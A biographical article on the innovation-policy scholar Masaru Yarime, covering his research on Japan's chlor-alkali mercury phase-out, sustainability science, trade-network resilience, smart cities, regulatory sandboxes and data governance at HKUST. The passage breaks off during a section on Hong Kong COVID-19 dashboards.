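# Masaru Yarime: career and research from the University of Tokyo to public policy at HKUST

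## Education and early research on environmental regulation, 1993 to 2005

Masaru Yarime (鎗目雅) is a Japanese scholar of innovation policy and an associate professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). HKUST's *Prof. Masaru YARIME* lists him in two divisions, Public Policy and Environment and Sustainability. He trained as a chemical engineer before taking a doctorate in economics and policy studies. In his early research, he studied what firms build instead when a government restricts a polluting technology, a question that needs both kinds of training.

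The economics of technological change is the study of how technologies arise, spread and replace one another, and how firms, rules and markets affect this. Economists in the field tend to focus less on the lone inventor than on the innovation system, meaning the firms, universities, public bodies and rules whose interaction produces and spreads new technology. They also recognize that the better technology may lose. Technological lock-in is the persistence of an established technology because investment, skills and infrastructure have grown up around it. The standard example, from the economic historian Paul David, is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it because offices had bought it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Unruh (2000) extended the idea to fossil fuels in *Understanding carbon lock-in*. In his account, energy technologies and the institutions that govern them reinforce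 each other, so carbon-saving alternatives spread slowly even where they seem to have the economic advantage.

### From chemical engineering to economics

Yarime received a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering from the University of Tokyo in March 1993 and a master's in the same subject from the California Institute of Technology in June 1995. In the one surviving paper from his engineering years, *Bubble Characteristics of Circulating Three-Phase Fluidized Bed*, Yarime, Tsutsumi and colleagues (1995) studied bubbles in a column where flowing gas and liquid keep glass beads in suspension. The column was five metres high and about 25 millimetres across. They varied the size of the beads and observed the bubbles through a bore scope. Bubble sizes followed a log-normal distribution. When the liquid moved fast, turbulence outweighed the effect of the beads on average bubble size.

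In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *From End-of-Pipe Technology to Clean Technology* (2003), Yarime thanks Yasunori Baba of the University of Tokyo for introducing him to the economics of technological change when Yarime was a senior student of chemical engineering. He also dates his first arrival in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, to 1995.

According to *鎗目 雅*, his entry in the Japanese researcher database researchmap, Yarime became a research assistant at the Maastricht institute of the United Nations University (UNU) in September 1996. He moved to UNU's Institute of Advanced Studies in Tokyo as a doctoral fellow in October 1997, returned to Maastricht in July 1998, and from September 1999 held a Huygens scholarship from the Dutch organisation for international cooperation in higher education. In October 2001 he joined the University of Tokyo as a research associate, before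 finishing his thesis. Maastricht University awarded him the doctorate on 8 May 2003. Lynn Mytelka supervised the thesis, and Robin Cowan, René Kemp and W. E. Steinmueller examined it.

His official biographies give different names for two of these employers because both were later renamed. The University of Tokyo's *Masaru Yarime* and the Japan Science and Technology Agency's 2007 biography, *Prof. Masaru Yarime*, both place his 2001 post at the Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology. On researchmap, he lists a centre for "advanced economic engineering" and notes that it is now the Research Center. The Maastricht institute was called the Institute for New Technologies (UNU/INTECH) when he worked there in the 1990s, but some biographies use its current name, UNU-MERIT.

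Yarime's first substantial publication from Maastricht introduced the problem he took up in his thesis. In *Technology Trends in Pollution-Intensive Industries*, Bartzokas and Yarime (1997) reviewed seven industries, including paper, steel, fertilizer and textiles. In most of them they found end-of-pipe technology, which captures pollution after an existing process has made it. Clean technology, which avoids making the pollution, was much rarer. Firms had adopted it mostly where reusing energy, water or raw materials cut their costs, and had seldom changed the underlying chemistry. For his thesis, Yarime chose an industry in which one region had changed the chemistry while another had mostly kept the old processes for a long time.

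### Three ways to make chlorine

The chlor-alkali industry passes an electric current through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda (sodium hydroxide), two basic chemicals that many other industries need. The process also produces hydrogen. The difficulty is keeping the chlorine, which forms at one electrode, away from the caustic soda and hydrogen, which come from the other.

In the mercury process, liquid mercury is the negative electrode and absorbs the sodium, which then reacts with water in a separate vessel. The caustic soda is very pure, but some mercury escapes. The diaphragm process puts a porous barrier between the electrodes. It needs no mercury, but salty water seeps through the barrier and contaminates the product. The ion-exchange membrane process replaces that barrier with a plastic sheet that lets sodium ions through and holds back chloride, which gives pure caustic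 soda without mercury. Chemists had the idea for the membrane process in the 1950s, but they lacked a membrane that could withstand chlorine on one side and strong alkali on the other.

Electricity is a large part of the cost of all three processes. Yarime and Parto (2005), in *Governance of Technological Change*, report that Japan's chlor-alkali plants used about 10.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 1996, or 3 percent of all industrial consumption. A small difference in efficiency can therefore determine which process a firm prefers.

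### Japan bans the process

Minamata disease, which doctors first reported in 1956, is methylmercury poisoning. People around Minamata Bay in southern Japan developed it after eating contaminated seafood, and by the end of 1972 there were at least 700 patients. In May and June 1973 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported suspected cases near two other industrial areas, both with chlor-alkali plants. Fishermen demonstrated along the coast and forced some plants to stop operating.

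Yarime and Parto show that the scientific evidence against these plants was weak at the time. The Environment Agency examined residents of nine coastal areas and found no case outside Minamata Bay and the seas around it. Chlor-alkali plants also released only inorganic mercury, not methylmercury. The fear had some basis, because inorganic mercury can turn into methylmercury in the environment, though scientists were unsure how. In June 1973 the government nevertheless set up a council of twelve ministries and agencies, which told producers to convert as many mercury plants as possible to the diaphragm process by September 1975. The industry association objected, and in November the council settled on converting two thirds of the plants by that date and the rest by March 1978. The mercury process then accounted for 95 percent of the country's capacity.

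Two years is too short to invent a process. Firms bought diaphragm technology, mostly from American suppliers, and the results were poor:

- Diaphragm plants used about 3,400 kilowatt-hours per tonne of caustic soda against 3,200 for mercury plants, just as the oil crisis pushed the industry's electricity price from 3.10 yen per kilowatt-hour in 1970 to 9.10 yen in 1977.
- About a quarter of uses, rayon above all, could not take the lower-quality product.
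- From June 1975 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry had to arrange barter between producers so that diaphragm and mercury operators sold both grades in the same proportion. From October 1976 the mercury operators also paid the others compensation.

The first phase finished in April 1976, half a year late, with the diaphragm process at about 60 percent of capacity. The remaining mercury producers lobbied for a delay. In May 1977 the council suspended the second phase after hearing that the membrane process was advancing quickly. Four academics then assessed the new process using documents, interviews and plant visits. In October 1977 they judged it fit for industrial use but asked for at least two more years of operating data, and in 1979 they concluded that it matched the mercury process on quality and used less energy. The council moved the deadline to the end of 1984. The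 last mercury plant converted in June 1986, and by 1999 the membrane process accounted for more than 95 percent of capacity. Japan's Ministry of the Environment credits the conversion to "effort made by the industry", which is generous given that firms had fought the first deadline and lobbied to postpone the second.

Firms later converted all the new diaphragm plants again, after an average of ten years, although a chemical plant normally runs for about forty. Assuming that the two kinds of plant cost the same to build, Yarime and Parto calculate that more than 90 percent of the 231.8 billion yen spent in the first phase went into plants that firms soon scrapped. That is about a third of the industry's total turnover from 1973 to 1977.

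To find out who produced the membrane process, they counted successful Japanese patent applications from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Asahi Chemical Industry, Asahi Glass and Tokuyama Soda stood out. All three had worked on membranes in the 1960s to get salt out of seawater. Firms such as Kureha Chemical Industry and Osaka Soda, which had been just as inventive with the mercury process but had no membrane background, put their research into the diaphragm process, which proved to be the wrong successor. The government paid for none of the membrane research directly. On this account, it contributed by guaranteeing a market, since every mercury plant in the country would need a replacement by a known date.

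Asahi Glass, now AGC, gives a similar account in a profile published by JASE-W, a Japanese business alliance for energy technology. The company says it began work on membranes for caustic soda in 1974 in response to a government request.

### Europe limits emissions

The mercury process was also dominant in Western Europe in the late 1960s, but governments there regulated it differently. Yarime (2007), in *Promoting green innovation or prolonging the existing technology*, found that they set limits on mercury emissions and tightened them in steps. The OSPAR Commission, which administers the convention protecting the North-East Atlantic, lists the international measures: limits for existing plants in 1981, a decision on new mercury-cell plants in 1982, a recommendation on discharges to water in 1985 and a decision on emissions to air in 1990.

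Firms responded sensibly to the rules by putting their research into end-of-pipe equipment and tighter control of the mercury process, and emissions fell a good deal. This allowed companies to keep building mercury plants, which they then had good reason to run for their full life. Yarime concludes that success at cleaning up the old process helped to prolong it, a form of lock-in to which regulation contributed. By 1998, according to the 2005 paper, about 60 percent of Western European plants still used mercury and only about 10 percent used membranes, while more than 90 percent of Japanese plants used membranes and none used mercury.

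The gap lasted well beyond his study. According to the OSPAR Commission's *Mercury losses from the chlor-alkali industry in 2017*, all plants met the 1990 limit of 2 grams of mercury to air per tonne of chlorine, and these emissions had fallen by about 59 percent since 2014. This progress in pollution control came three decades after Japan had stopped using the process.

Yarime has reservations about the strict approach. He calls Japan's first schedule hasty and inflexible and the money spent on diaphragm plants wasted. In a 472-page book published in 2009 with the same main title as the thesis, he developed the argument that weak rules keep old processes in use, while very strict ones can push firms into a clean technology that turns out to be the wrong one. He and Parto recommend a strict goal on a long timetable, with dates that can be revised as evidence comes in and with industry and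 outside experts in the discussion.

The advice is good but harder to follow than it sounds. Nobody in 1973 knew that the membrane process would work, and Yarime and Parto call a slower schedule unrealistic given the severity of Minamata disease. There is also a tension in the recommendation. The fixed deadline made the future market certain, which they think drew firms into membrane research, and a government known to postpone deadlines offers less certainty. Japan could relax its timetable in 1977 without losing this effect because it had already forced most of the industry to move, at great cost, and it never gave up the goal.

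### The Porter hypothesis

The study bears on the debate over whether environmental rules hurt business. The usual view is that they do, because firms spend money on pollution control without producing more. The Porter hypothesis, named after the Harvard business scholar Michael Porter, holds that strict environmental rules can spur innovation, which can make firms more competitive. Economists usually distinguish a weak version, in which regulation causes some innovation, from a strong one, in which the gains exceed the cost of complying.

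The Japanese case is good evidence for the weak version. Patents on membranes rose rapidly after the early 1970s, while patents on the mercury process fell once the government decided to abolish it. Whether the case supports the strong version depends on which firms one considers. The membrane firms sold their technology across Japan and then to producers in Taiwan, South Korea and China, but the producers that had installed diaphragm cells paid for two conversions. Yarime and Parto accept that the case offers support for both sides of the debate, and they do not total the industry's gains and losses.

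Unlike a statistical average over many industries, a comparison of two regions can show that an effect is possible and trace how it came about, firm by firm. But it cannot isolate the effect of the regulation. Japan also had the Minamata mercury poisoning, a steep rise in electricity prices, and three companies that happened to know about membranes. The timing of Nafion is a bigger problem for the argument. The American company Du Pont released this membrane, which was tough enough to help make the process practical, at almost the same time as the phase-out decision, so both are plausible causes of the rise in patents.

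In 1998, more than 70 percent of plants in the United States used the diaphragm process and only about 10 percent used membranes, much as in Europe, although Nafion was an American invention. That suggests the membrane alone was not enough to make firms scrap working plants, which supports Yarime's reading, though the evidence covers only one industry in three places. He returned to the question in 2026 with a broader comparison of market-based and command-and-control policies.

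### New materials and natural gas trucks

Baba, who had drawn Yarime into the field, was also a regular co-author. In 1997 the two had published a study with Hiroyuki Hatashima of how Japanese firms were moving towards closed-loop recycling. After Yarime returned to Tokyo, he and Baba studied titanium dioxide photocatalysts, which use light to break down dirt and are used in self-cleaning tiles and glass. The University of Tokyo had played a large part in the science, so the case was well suited to studying how knowledge moves through an innovation system from a university laboratory into a firm's product.

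City University of Hong Kong's *Dr. Masaru YARIME* lists a series of talks on the subject in 2004 and 2005, several of them with Baba and Naohiro Shichijo. The research included mapping networks of joint patent applications, in which organisations that file a patent together count as linked. In 2010 the three published an article on the role of "core researchers" in successful university-industry collaboration on advanced materials. Yarime also returned to regulation, using the network approach in two 2005 conference papers on how environmental rules and research networks developed together around lead-free solder in Japan, Europe and the United States.

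His other study with roots in these years, *Public coordination for escaping from technological lock-in* (2009), examines the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's attempt to replace diesel vehicles with low-emission ones, particularly those running on compressed natural gas, without a ban. Yarime treats the obstacle as a failure of coordination. Hauliers will not buy gas trucks without filling stations, fuel companies will not build stations without trucks, and manufacturers will not develop models for a market that does not exist. Diesel therefore stays in use even though each party is acting reasonably. A public body can help by bringing the parties together so that each learns what the others intend to do. This leaves the market in place, whereas direct regulation would override it.

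University of Tokyo lecture slides by Hideaki Shiroyama, a scholar of public administration and later a frequent collaborator of Yarime's, give some idea of how this went. The city's council held four meetings with fuel suppliers such as Tokyo Gas and Cosmo Oil, vehicle makers including Isuzu and Toyota, and large fleet users such as the delivery companies Sagawa Express and Yamato Transport. The technology posed few problems, but gas vehicles cost 30 to 50 percent more and needed subsidies from the city and a national energy agency. Sagawa's own reason for taking part was its public image after the Kyoto climate conference. The slides list three filling stations for Tokyo Gas in 2000 and five for each year from 2001 to 2005. They list five for Cosmo in 2001, and the only figures after that are for Tokyo Gas.

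## The University of Tokyo, UCL and sustainability science, 2005 to 2016

In April 2005 Yarime became a senior research fellow at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research body of Japan's science ministry. He had lectured there with Baba and Shichijo in July 2004 on their photocatalyst research. After a year he returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in the Graduate School of Frontier Sciences, and he remained a visiting fellow at NISTEP.

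Yarime's new post was in the Graduate Program in Sustainability Science, a field that draws on many disciplines to study how societies and the environment affect each other and to find practical solutions. He taught one course there on innovation and sustainability and another on systems thinking and consensus building. In 2009 he became an editor of the journal *Sustainability Science*. He had previously studied mostly firms and the governments that regulate them, but now he also began to study universities, including what they could do besides publish papers and file patents.

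### The move to public policy

According to City University of Hong Kong, Yarime taught a course called "Science, Technology and Public Policy" at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy (GraSPP) from the winter of 2009 and became adjunct faculty in October 2010. In April 2013 he moved to a full post there as project associate professor in STIG, the school's education and research programme in Science, Technology, and Innovation Governance. STIG teaches graduate students how governments support new technology and deal with its risks. Yarime added a course on the economics of innovation and another in which students worked through policy cases.

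The University of Tokyo translates 特任 (*tokunin*, literally "specially appointed") as "Project" in job titles. The prefix marks a fixed-term post, which the university usually funds from a particular programme's budget. The university's *鎗目 雅 YARIME, Masaru* gives the full Japanese title, but the school's 2013 English profile lists him only as "Associate Professor". The shorter title leaves out a change in his appointment, because his previous post did not have the prefix.

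### The honorary post at UCL

His first recorded connection with University College London (UCL) was a talk on 14 June 2013 at its Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP). The talk was about STEaPP as a place where disciplines, sectors and countries could work together. In May 2014 he spoke at the department's research symposium and became an honorary reader.

Reader was a senior British academic rank, just below professor. Yarime's readership was honorary, an unpaid affiliation for someone employed elsewhere, and his job was still in Tokyo. City University's profile lists the readership alongside his salaried posts, so it could be mistaken for employment.

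The University of Tokyo's STIG profile lists his UCL appointment but describes no duties, and the activities that can be traced are talks and workshops. In March 2015 Yarime and Jason Blackstock, the head of STEaPP, gave two joint talks in Tokyo on successive days, the first at the Science Council of Japan and the second at a Japan Science and Technology Agency workshop. Both concerned what the organisers called a "super-cyber society", and in the second they proposed economic and policy studies of big data. That June Yarime spoke at a STEaPP workshop on scientific advisers. His list of courses includes none at UCL. GraSPP's current profile gives his UCL title as honorary associate professor, which is also an affiliation.

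### Who works with whom

Yarime had used joint patent applications to map who worked with whom on new materials. In *Towards institutional analysis of sustainability science*, Yarime, Takeda and Kajikawa (2010) similarly used scientific articles to study which countries' researchers wrote papers together across a whole research field. They found the articles by searching for any word beginning with "sustainab", according to a follow-up by Kajikawa (2011).

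Researchers in more countries were publishing on sustainability, a growing share of articles had authors in more than one country, and these collaborations involved a widening range of countries. But researchers tended to collaborate with others in neighbouring countries. Countries specialised in different topics, and so did the collaborations between them.

Yarime and colleagues accept that regional groups have advantages, since people who already know each other share knowledge easily. But they worry about problems such as climate change, which require many kinds of knowledge from many places. If people who study different parts of such a problem rarely collaborate, perhaps nobody will put the parts together. They recommend institutions that link the regions.

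The search term is a weak point because it captures articles that use the word "sustainable" in passing and misses work on topics such as fisheries or soil that never uses it. Scientists in many fields also collaborate more with neighbours than with distant colleagues, so the regional pattern may have little to do with sustainability. The warning about climate change is a reasonable inference from the pattern, but counting co-authors cannot show that a lack of distant collaboration left any problem unsolved.

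### Universities that try to change a city

Yarime supervised Gregory Trencher's doctoral thesis at Tokyo, *Co-creative university partnerships for urban transformations towards sustainability*. It is about co-creation, in which universities, government, firms and citizens work together to produce knowledge and test solutions in a real place.

*Beyond the Third Mission* (Trencher, Yarime and colleagues, 2014), the main paper from this collaboration, takes its title from a common description of what universities do, in which teaching is the first mission, research the second, and contributing to the economy the third, chiefly through patents, licences and spin-off companies. Yarime's work with Baba on photocatalysts had been about this third kind of contribution, but the 2014 paper is much more critical of it. Trencher and colleagues argue that money draws technology transfer into a few fields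 and that it does little for the environment. They cite 2009 figures in which environmental science accounted for 1.0 percent of patent disclosures by American universities, hospitals and research institutes, against 24.5 percent for medicine.

They propose co-creation for sustainability as the possible beginning of a fourth mission. To find out how common it was, they searched the web, the academic literature and databases of projects for partnerships that met four conditions:

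- The partnership aimed to make a particular place, or a part of society such as its energy system, more sustainable.
- A university started it, coordinated it or led it.
- It had formal partners.
- It mainly served people outside the university.

They found 38, of which 18 were in Europe, 16 in North America and only four in Asia. Twenty-one were "comprehensive", working on several systems at once, such as buildings, transport and energy. The other 17 concentrated on one or two.

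Trencher and colleagues then sorted the activities into five channels and asked the leaders of each partnership which ones they used. The channels were producing and spreading knowledge, demonstrating technology, technology transfer and economic development, rebuilding the built or natural environment, and socio-technical experiments. Socio-technical experiments are small-scale trials of new arrangements, such as a car-sharing scheme or a local food network. Comprehensive partnerships used 3.6 channels on average and focused ones 3.0. Nine of the 38 partnerships used all five channels, while five used only one. Producing and spreading knowledge was the most common channel and technology transfer the least common, which supports the claim that these partnerships do something other than the third mission.

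The paper's support for the rest of the argument is less clear. The conditions favour ambitious partnerships, so the 38 cases show that such partnerships exist in many countries but not what share of universities have them. Trencher and colleagues say that they must have missed many, partly because of language, which may explain the small number in Asia. They also had ties to some of the partnerships. One belonged to the University of Tokyo, and Yarime had spoken at one of its workshops in 2011. Another belonged to Lund University, where a co-author worked. Above all, the survey recorded the partnerships' activities rather than their results, and the two longer case studies were explicitly not meant to measure results either.

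Those case studies are still the most instructive part of the paper. In Basel, the Swiss Federal Institutes of Technology (ETH) worked with the city towards a "2000-watt society", in which each person's use of primary energy would fall to a constant 2000 watts with no loss of living standards. ETH provided 400,000 francs for the first ten years, and industry and government were to provide the rest. The partners ran taxis on natural gas and biogas, tested a hydrogen-powered street sweeper, and set building codes 10 percent stricter than the national standard. In 2008 a new ETH leadership adopted a different target, one tonne of carbon dioxide per person, and dismissed the 2000-watt goal as a "metaphor". ETH reduced its support, but the city continued the project and committed 2.6 million francs for 2013 to 2017.

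Trencher and colleagues present ETH as a front-runner for the new mission. The history could equally be a warning, because a change of leadership was enough to end the university's commitment, and the city kept the project going.

The other case, Oberlin College in Ohio, was at an earlier stage. The college planned to work with the surrounding town of about 8,000 people to go beyond carbon neutrality, rebuild a 13-acre block of the town centre and set aside 20,000 acres for food, timber and biofuel. Early estimates put the cost at $140 million. Some parts already existed, such as displays showing residents their buildings' water and energy use, but most were still planned.

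Universities that want staff to do this kind of work also have to reward them for it. According to the 2014 paper, the obstacle is that academic careers depend on a steady flow of publications, and years spent working with a city council produce few. Yarime, Trencher and colleagues had examined how to combine teaching, research and work with outside partners in a 2012 paper, *Establishing sustainability science in higher education institutions*.

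### Efficiency and resilience

Yarime's other frequent co-author from these years was Ali Kharrazi, who holds a doctorate in sustainability science from the University of Tokyo, according to his profile at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. They took a method that the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz and others had developed for food webs and applied it to trade. The method measures where a network lies between two extremes. At one extreme, each predator eats a single prey, and the ecosystem wastes little but collapses easily. At the other, everything eats everything, so food can take many alternative routes but there are no main ones.

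A small example shows how it works. Suppose that two exporters, A and B, each sell 50 units of oil a year, and two importers, X and Y, each buy 50. There are many ways to arrange the trade, and three of them are enough here:

| Arrangement | A to X | A to Y | B to X | B to Y | Efficiency | Redundancy | Efficiency as share of total | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
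| Mostly paired | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Fully mixed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Efficiency" here measures how far each exporter's oil is tied to a particular importer, not cost. To calculate it, one divides each link's actual share of all trade by the share it would have if everyone traded evenly with everyone, takes the base-2 logarithm, and averages the results, weighted by share of trade. In the mostly paired network, even trading would give every link 0.25. The two large links have 0.45 each and the two small ones 0.05 each, so efficiency is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53.

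Redundancy is the freedom that remains. Efficiency and redundancy add up to a total that depends on how widely trade is spread over the links. If α is efficiency as a share of that total, robustness is −α ln α. Robustness is zero when α is 0 or 1 and highest when α is about 0.37, which is almost exactly the value for the mostly paired network.

If A stops exporting, X loses all its oil in the network of separate pairs, because it has no other supplier. In the mostly paired network, X loses 90 percent, but it already buys a little from B and can try to buy more. In the fully mixed network, each importer loses half. The fully mixed network spreads this shock best, yet its robustness score is zero. The score is higher when a network balances direct routes with spare ones, and it does not predict how much supply the network would lose in a given failure.

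In *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks*, Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2013) applied the method to six international networks: oil, iron and steel, foreign direct investment, two sets of general commodity trade, and "virtual water", the water used to produce traded goods. They concluded that all six could become more efficient without losing robustness. In terms of the example, world trade lay between fully mixed and mostly paired. The networks' robustness changed over time much as it does in a young ecosystem.

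The result is surprising because people often describe global trade as too lean, but it depends on the analogy with nature. The peak at 0.37 comes from the formula, and the fact that ecosystems do well near some balance doesn't establish that oil markets would. The method also covers only flows between countries, so two exporters that ship through the same strait count as separate suppliers, even though closing the strait would disrupt both.

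In *Quantifying the Sustainability of Integrated Urban Waste and Energy Networks*, Kharrazi and Yarime (2012) had proposed using the approach within a city, and drew up a model with eight compartments and 28 flows for later studies to fill with data. In *Examining the Ecology of Commodity Trade Networks using an Ecological Information-Based Approach*, Kharrazi, Kraines and colleagues (2015) returned to trade and found that different commodity networks share a pattern on this measure. The group, usually with the Tokyo researcher Steven Kraines, also used related measures of diversity to study the resilience of national energy systems.

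### Phosphorus

Farmers need phosphorus for fertilizer, and most of it comes from rock mined in a few countries. Much of it ends up in rivers and sewage, from which it can in principle be recovered. Recovery is partly a chemical problem and partly an organisational one, since sewage works, fertilizer makers, farmers and several ministries would all have to cooperate. Yarime worked on this problem with Shiroyama and with Roland Scholz, a Swiss-based scholar who studies how researchers and practitioners can work together.

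Scholz helped lead Global TraPs, an international project on phosphorus management that brought scientists together with companies and public bodies. Yarime took part in its group on losses and recycling, which met in Zurich in 2011 and in Morocco in 2012, and he was first author, with fifteen co-authors, of the group's chapter in the project's 2014 book. In January 2012 he joined a Japanese council of universities, firms and government on phosphorus. In 2015 he, Shiroyama and Makiko Matsuo published an analysis of the interests that help or hinder phosphorus recycling from Japanese sewage, which, like the gas trucks, was largely a problem of coordination.

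In these years he also published on subjects including hybrid and electric cars, an ageing rural district in northern Japan and microfinance in the Kibera slum in Nairobi. By 2015 he was speaking regularly about smart cities, which use sensors, networks and data to run services such as energy and transport.

### The Abe Fellowship

The American Social Science Research Council lists Yarime as a 2014 Abe Fellow. The Japan Foundation's Center for Global Partnership funds the fellowship, which supports research on policy questions that matter to Japan, the United States and other countries. Yarime held it from April 2015 to March 2017. His project compared how Japan, Europe and the United States use collaboration between universities, industry and government to deal with large social problems.

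From September 2015 to March 2016 he was a visiting scholar at the School of Public Policy of the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, where he lectured on Japan's innovation system and on policy for sustainability. He cannot have been there continuously, since his list of talks shows him in Tokyo every month from October to January and again in March. He had previously given a lecture at Georgia Tech in 2009.

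### Advisory work for international bodies

According to his biographies, Yarime "contributed to" initiatives of three international bodies. His City University profile gives his exact role in each, and the roles differ considerably.

From March 2012, Yarime sat on the advisory committee of E-RISC, a project run by the United Nations Environment Programme's Finance Initiative and the research group Global Footprint Network. The project examined whether investors in government bonds should take account of a country's environmental risks. For example, a country that relies heavily on imported food or timber may find it harder to repay its debts when prices rise. Yarime presented the project to Japanese financial firms and co-wrote a 2014 article with three others on how to include such risks in credit analysis. The article is stronger evidence of a contribution than the committee seat, though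 it does not show that any rating agency changed its methods.

In May 2014, after UNESCO nominated him, Yarime joined an expert group at IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity for governments. The group was preparing a catalogue of tools and methods for policymakers. He reported on its progress to meetings of Japanese experts in 2014 and 2015, which confirms that he was active in the group but not which parts of the catalogue he worked on.

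City University lists Yarime as an expert reviewer, from June 2012, of the volume on reducing emissions in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s Fifth Assessment Report. Expert reviewers comment on drafts but do not write the report. Specialists can put themselves forward, and this volume had several hundred reviewers. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies, so readers can check whether Yarime's had any effect.

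## The move to Hong Kong and research on data governance, from 2017

Yarime left his full-time post at GraSPP in January 2017 and joined the School of Energy and Environment at City University of Hong Kong as an associate professor. He stayed there for about twenty months and, according to researchmap, started at HKUST in September 2018. HKUST's environment division omits City University from its short biography of him. His published biographies give no reason for either move.

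HKUST set up its Division of Public Policy in 2017. According to HKUST's *Inaugural Newsletter Spring 2022* (2022), the division studies the policy side of new scientific and technological discoveries, which is close to what STIG did in Tokyo. On researchmap, Yarime dates both of his HKUST appointments, in public policy and in environment and sustainability, to September 2018. His University of Tokyo profile lists only the public policy post for that year, so the second may have come later. As of spring 2026, he was director of the MPhil and PhD programmes in public policy (HKUST, 2026), but it is unclear when he took on the role.

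GraSPP in Tokyo also made him a visiting associate professor in April 2017, three months after he left, and its courses for the 2025 academic year include his "Economic Analysis of Innovation". Researchmap lists the appointment as ending in March 2026, the end of that academic year, but HKUST's research portal shows no end date. Since September 2025 he has also been a visiting associate professor at Tohoku University's Graduate School of Environmental Studies, and he still holds his honorary post at UCL.

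### The AI Ethics and Governance Lab

By autumn 2024 Yarime was co-directing HKUST's AI Ethics and Governance Lab with Janet Hsiao, a cognitive scientist whose research includes how to make AI systems explainable. The lab is part of the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. The lab's founding director, the political scientist Kellee Tsai, has since become a dean at Northeastern University in the United States.

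HKUST's AI Ethics and Governance Lab lists research questions that include how to reduce bias in AI systems, make them safer and more reliable, and use them responsibly in critical services and the arts. Another question, how technology and policy can encourage innovation for sustainability, is the closest to Yarime's earlier work. The lab also compares Eastern and Western intellectual traditions, hoping to find ethical rules that could work in both.

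The lab's members come from computer science, philosophy, business and several social sciences. Their recent publications range from AI regulation to methods for generating video, so the lab seems to bring together people who already work on AI more than it pursues a single research programme. Members include Gleb Papyshev and Keith Chan, with whom Yarime has written on AI regulation.

### From energy to data

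Yarime's work on energy led him to study smart cities, and then data. In 2010 Japan's economy ministry chose four areas, Yokohama, Toyota City, Kitakyushu and the Keihanna district near Kyoto, for large trials of local energy management. Such trials soon raise questions about data. In a house with solar panels and an electric car, for example, the panels produce most electricity around midday, when the family may be out and the car may be parked somewhere else. To use the car's battery as storage, somebody has to know when the household uses power and where the car is. The same readings reveal when the house is empty, so even if the technology works, the residents still have to decide who may see them.

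Yarime's interests began to change before he left Tokyo. According to City University of Hong Kong, he became an expert member of Japan's IoT Acceleration Consortium, a body for promoting internet-connected devices, in December 2015. He gave a presentation on Japan's "smart communities" to an OECD working party in June 2016 and spoke in Singapore that August on the role of data in sustainable smart cities. In February and early March 2017, just after his move, he lectured on Japan's smart cities in London, Los Angeles, Rochester and Hong Kong. Later that year he published an article on the opportunities and difficulties of using large amounts of data to build smart cities.

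In a 2018 book chapter with Martin Karlsson, Yarime analysed Japan's smart cities as an innovation system, examining which organisations took part and what knowledge they developed. Government bodies and large electrical and electronics firms led the smart city work, which concentrated on energy and its uses in home appliances and electric vehicles. He followed this with a 2020 chapter on the role of public policy.

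This kind of system suits the development of equipment. An electronics firm can perfect a home energy controller largely by itself. A service that combines electricity, transport and health records is harder to build, because organisations have to share records that each regards as its own. As with the gas trucks in Tokyo, nobody wants to move first, but sharing these records can also expose people's private lives.

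Several of his later studies with younger researchers are about this overlap between energy, cities and data. From 2019 he published a series of papers with Amanda Ahl and others on how households could use blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, to record and trade locally produced electricity. He and Papyshev wrote a 2021 paper on using city "digital twins", which are computer models of a city, to generate synthetic data about how people travel. Synthetic records imitate the patterns in real ones without describing actual journeys, so planners could in principle test a policy without tracking anyone. In 2024 he, Kevin Florentin and Motoharu Onuki published a study of citizen participation in Kashiwanoha, a smart city on a newly developed site near Tokyo.

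### Regulatory sandboxes

A city that wants to try delivery robots or a database linking several public services often faces rules written before either existed. In a regulatory sandbox, the authorities relax some rules so that a firm can test a new technology under supervision. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016, and Japan opened a national scheme for all industries in 2018.

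Under the Japanese scheme, a firm submits a plan that limits the trial to particular participants and a fixed period. The ministries responsible for the business and for the rule decide whether to approve the plan, after hearing from a committee of experts. If they approve it, the firm runs the trial and reports to the ministries, which can then use evidence from a small-scale test to decide whether to change the rule for everyone.

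Yarime applied the idea to smart cities in a chapter of *AI for Social Good*, a 2020 volume from the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, an association of Pacific Rim universities, and Google. He argues that the terms of a sandbox should be loose enough to allow for surprises but exact enough to keep the technology in line with what society wants, and that each city should adapt them to local conditions. He combines sandboxes with other ways of handling data, such as data trusts, in which an independent institution decides who may use an organisation's data and for what purpose. He also wants planners to work towards agreement among residents from the start.

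His research on chlorine shows why this approach is appealing. Japanese ministries set a deadline for the entire industry before anyone knew which replacement would work best, and a trial would have been a much cheaper way to discover the faults of the diaphragm process.

But the public still bears some risk. Pedestrians cannot easily avoid a street with cameras on it the way customers can decline to join a trial of a new bank account, even if they object to a trial that most residents support. A trial with a few hundred participants is unlikely to reveal a rare harm, and the firm running it has an interest in good results. Personal data may also remain after the trial unless its terms require deletion. A sandbox therefore depends heavily on its supervisor, who needs the expertise to spot a problem and the independence to stop a project that the city has been advertising.

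### COVID-19 dashboards in Hong Kong

During the pandemic, Yarime could study governments that were already publishing sensitive data every day. Hong Kong had three public dashboards with maps and frequent updates on COVID-19 cases. The health authorities ran one with a smart-city industry group, volunteers ran another, and a local app developer ran the third. Many residents had lost trust in the government after the protests of 2019, which made the city a difficult place for any public use of personal data.

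For *Increasing resilience via the use of personal data* (2021), Veronica Li, then an MPhil student at HKUST, and Yarime surveyed 804 adults between 24 May and 21 June 2021. Of these, 367 used dashboards. Li and Yarime also interviewed 11 of the users and obtained answers from the developers of all three dashboards.

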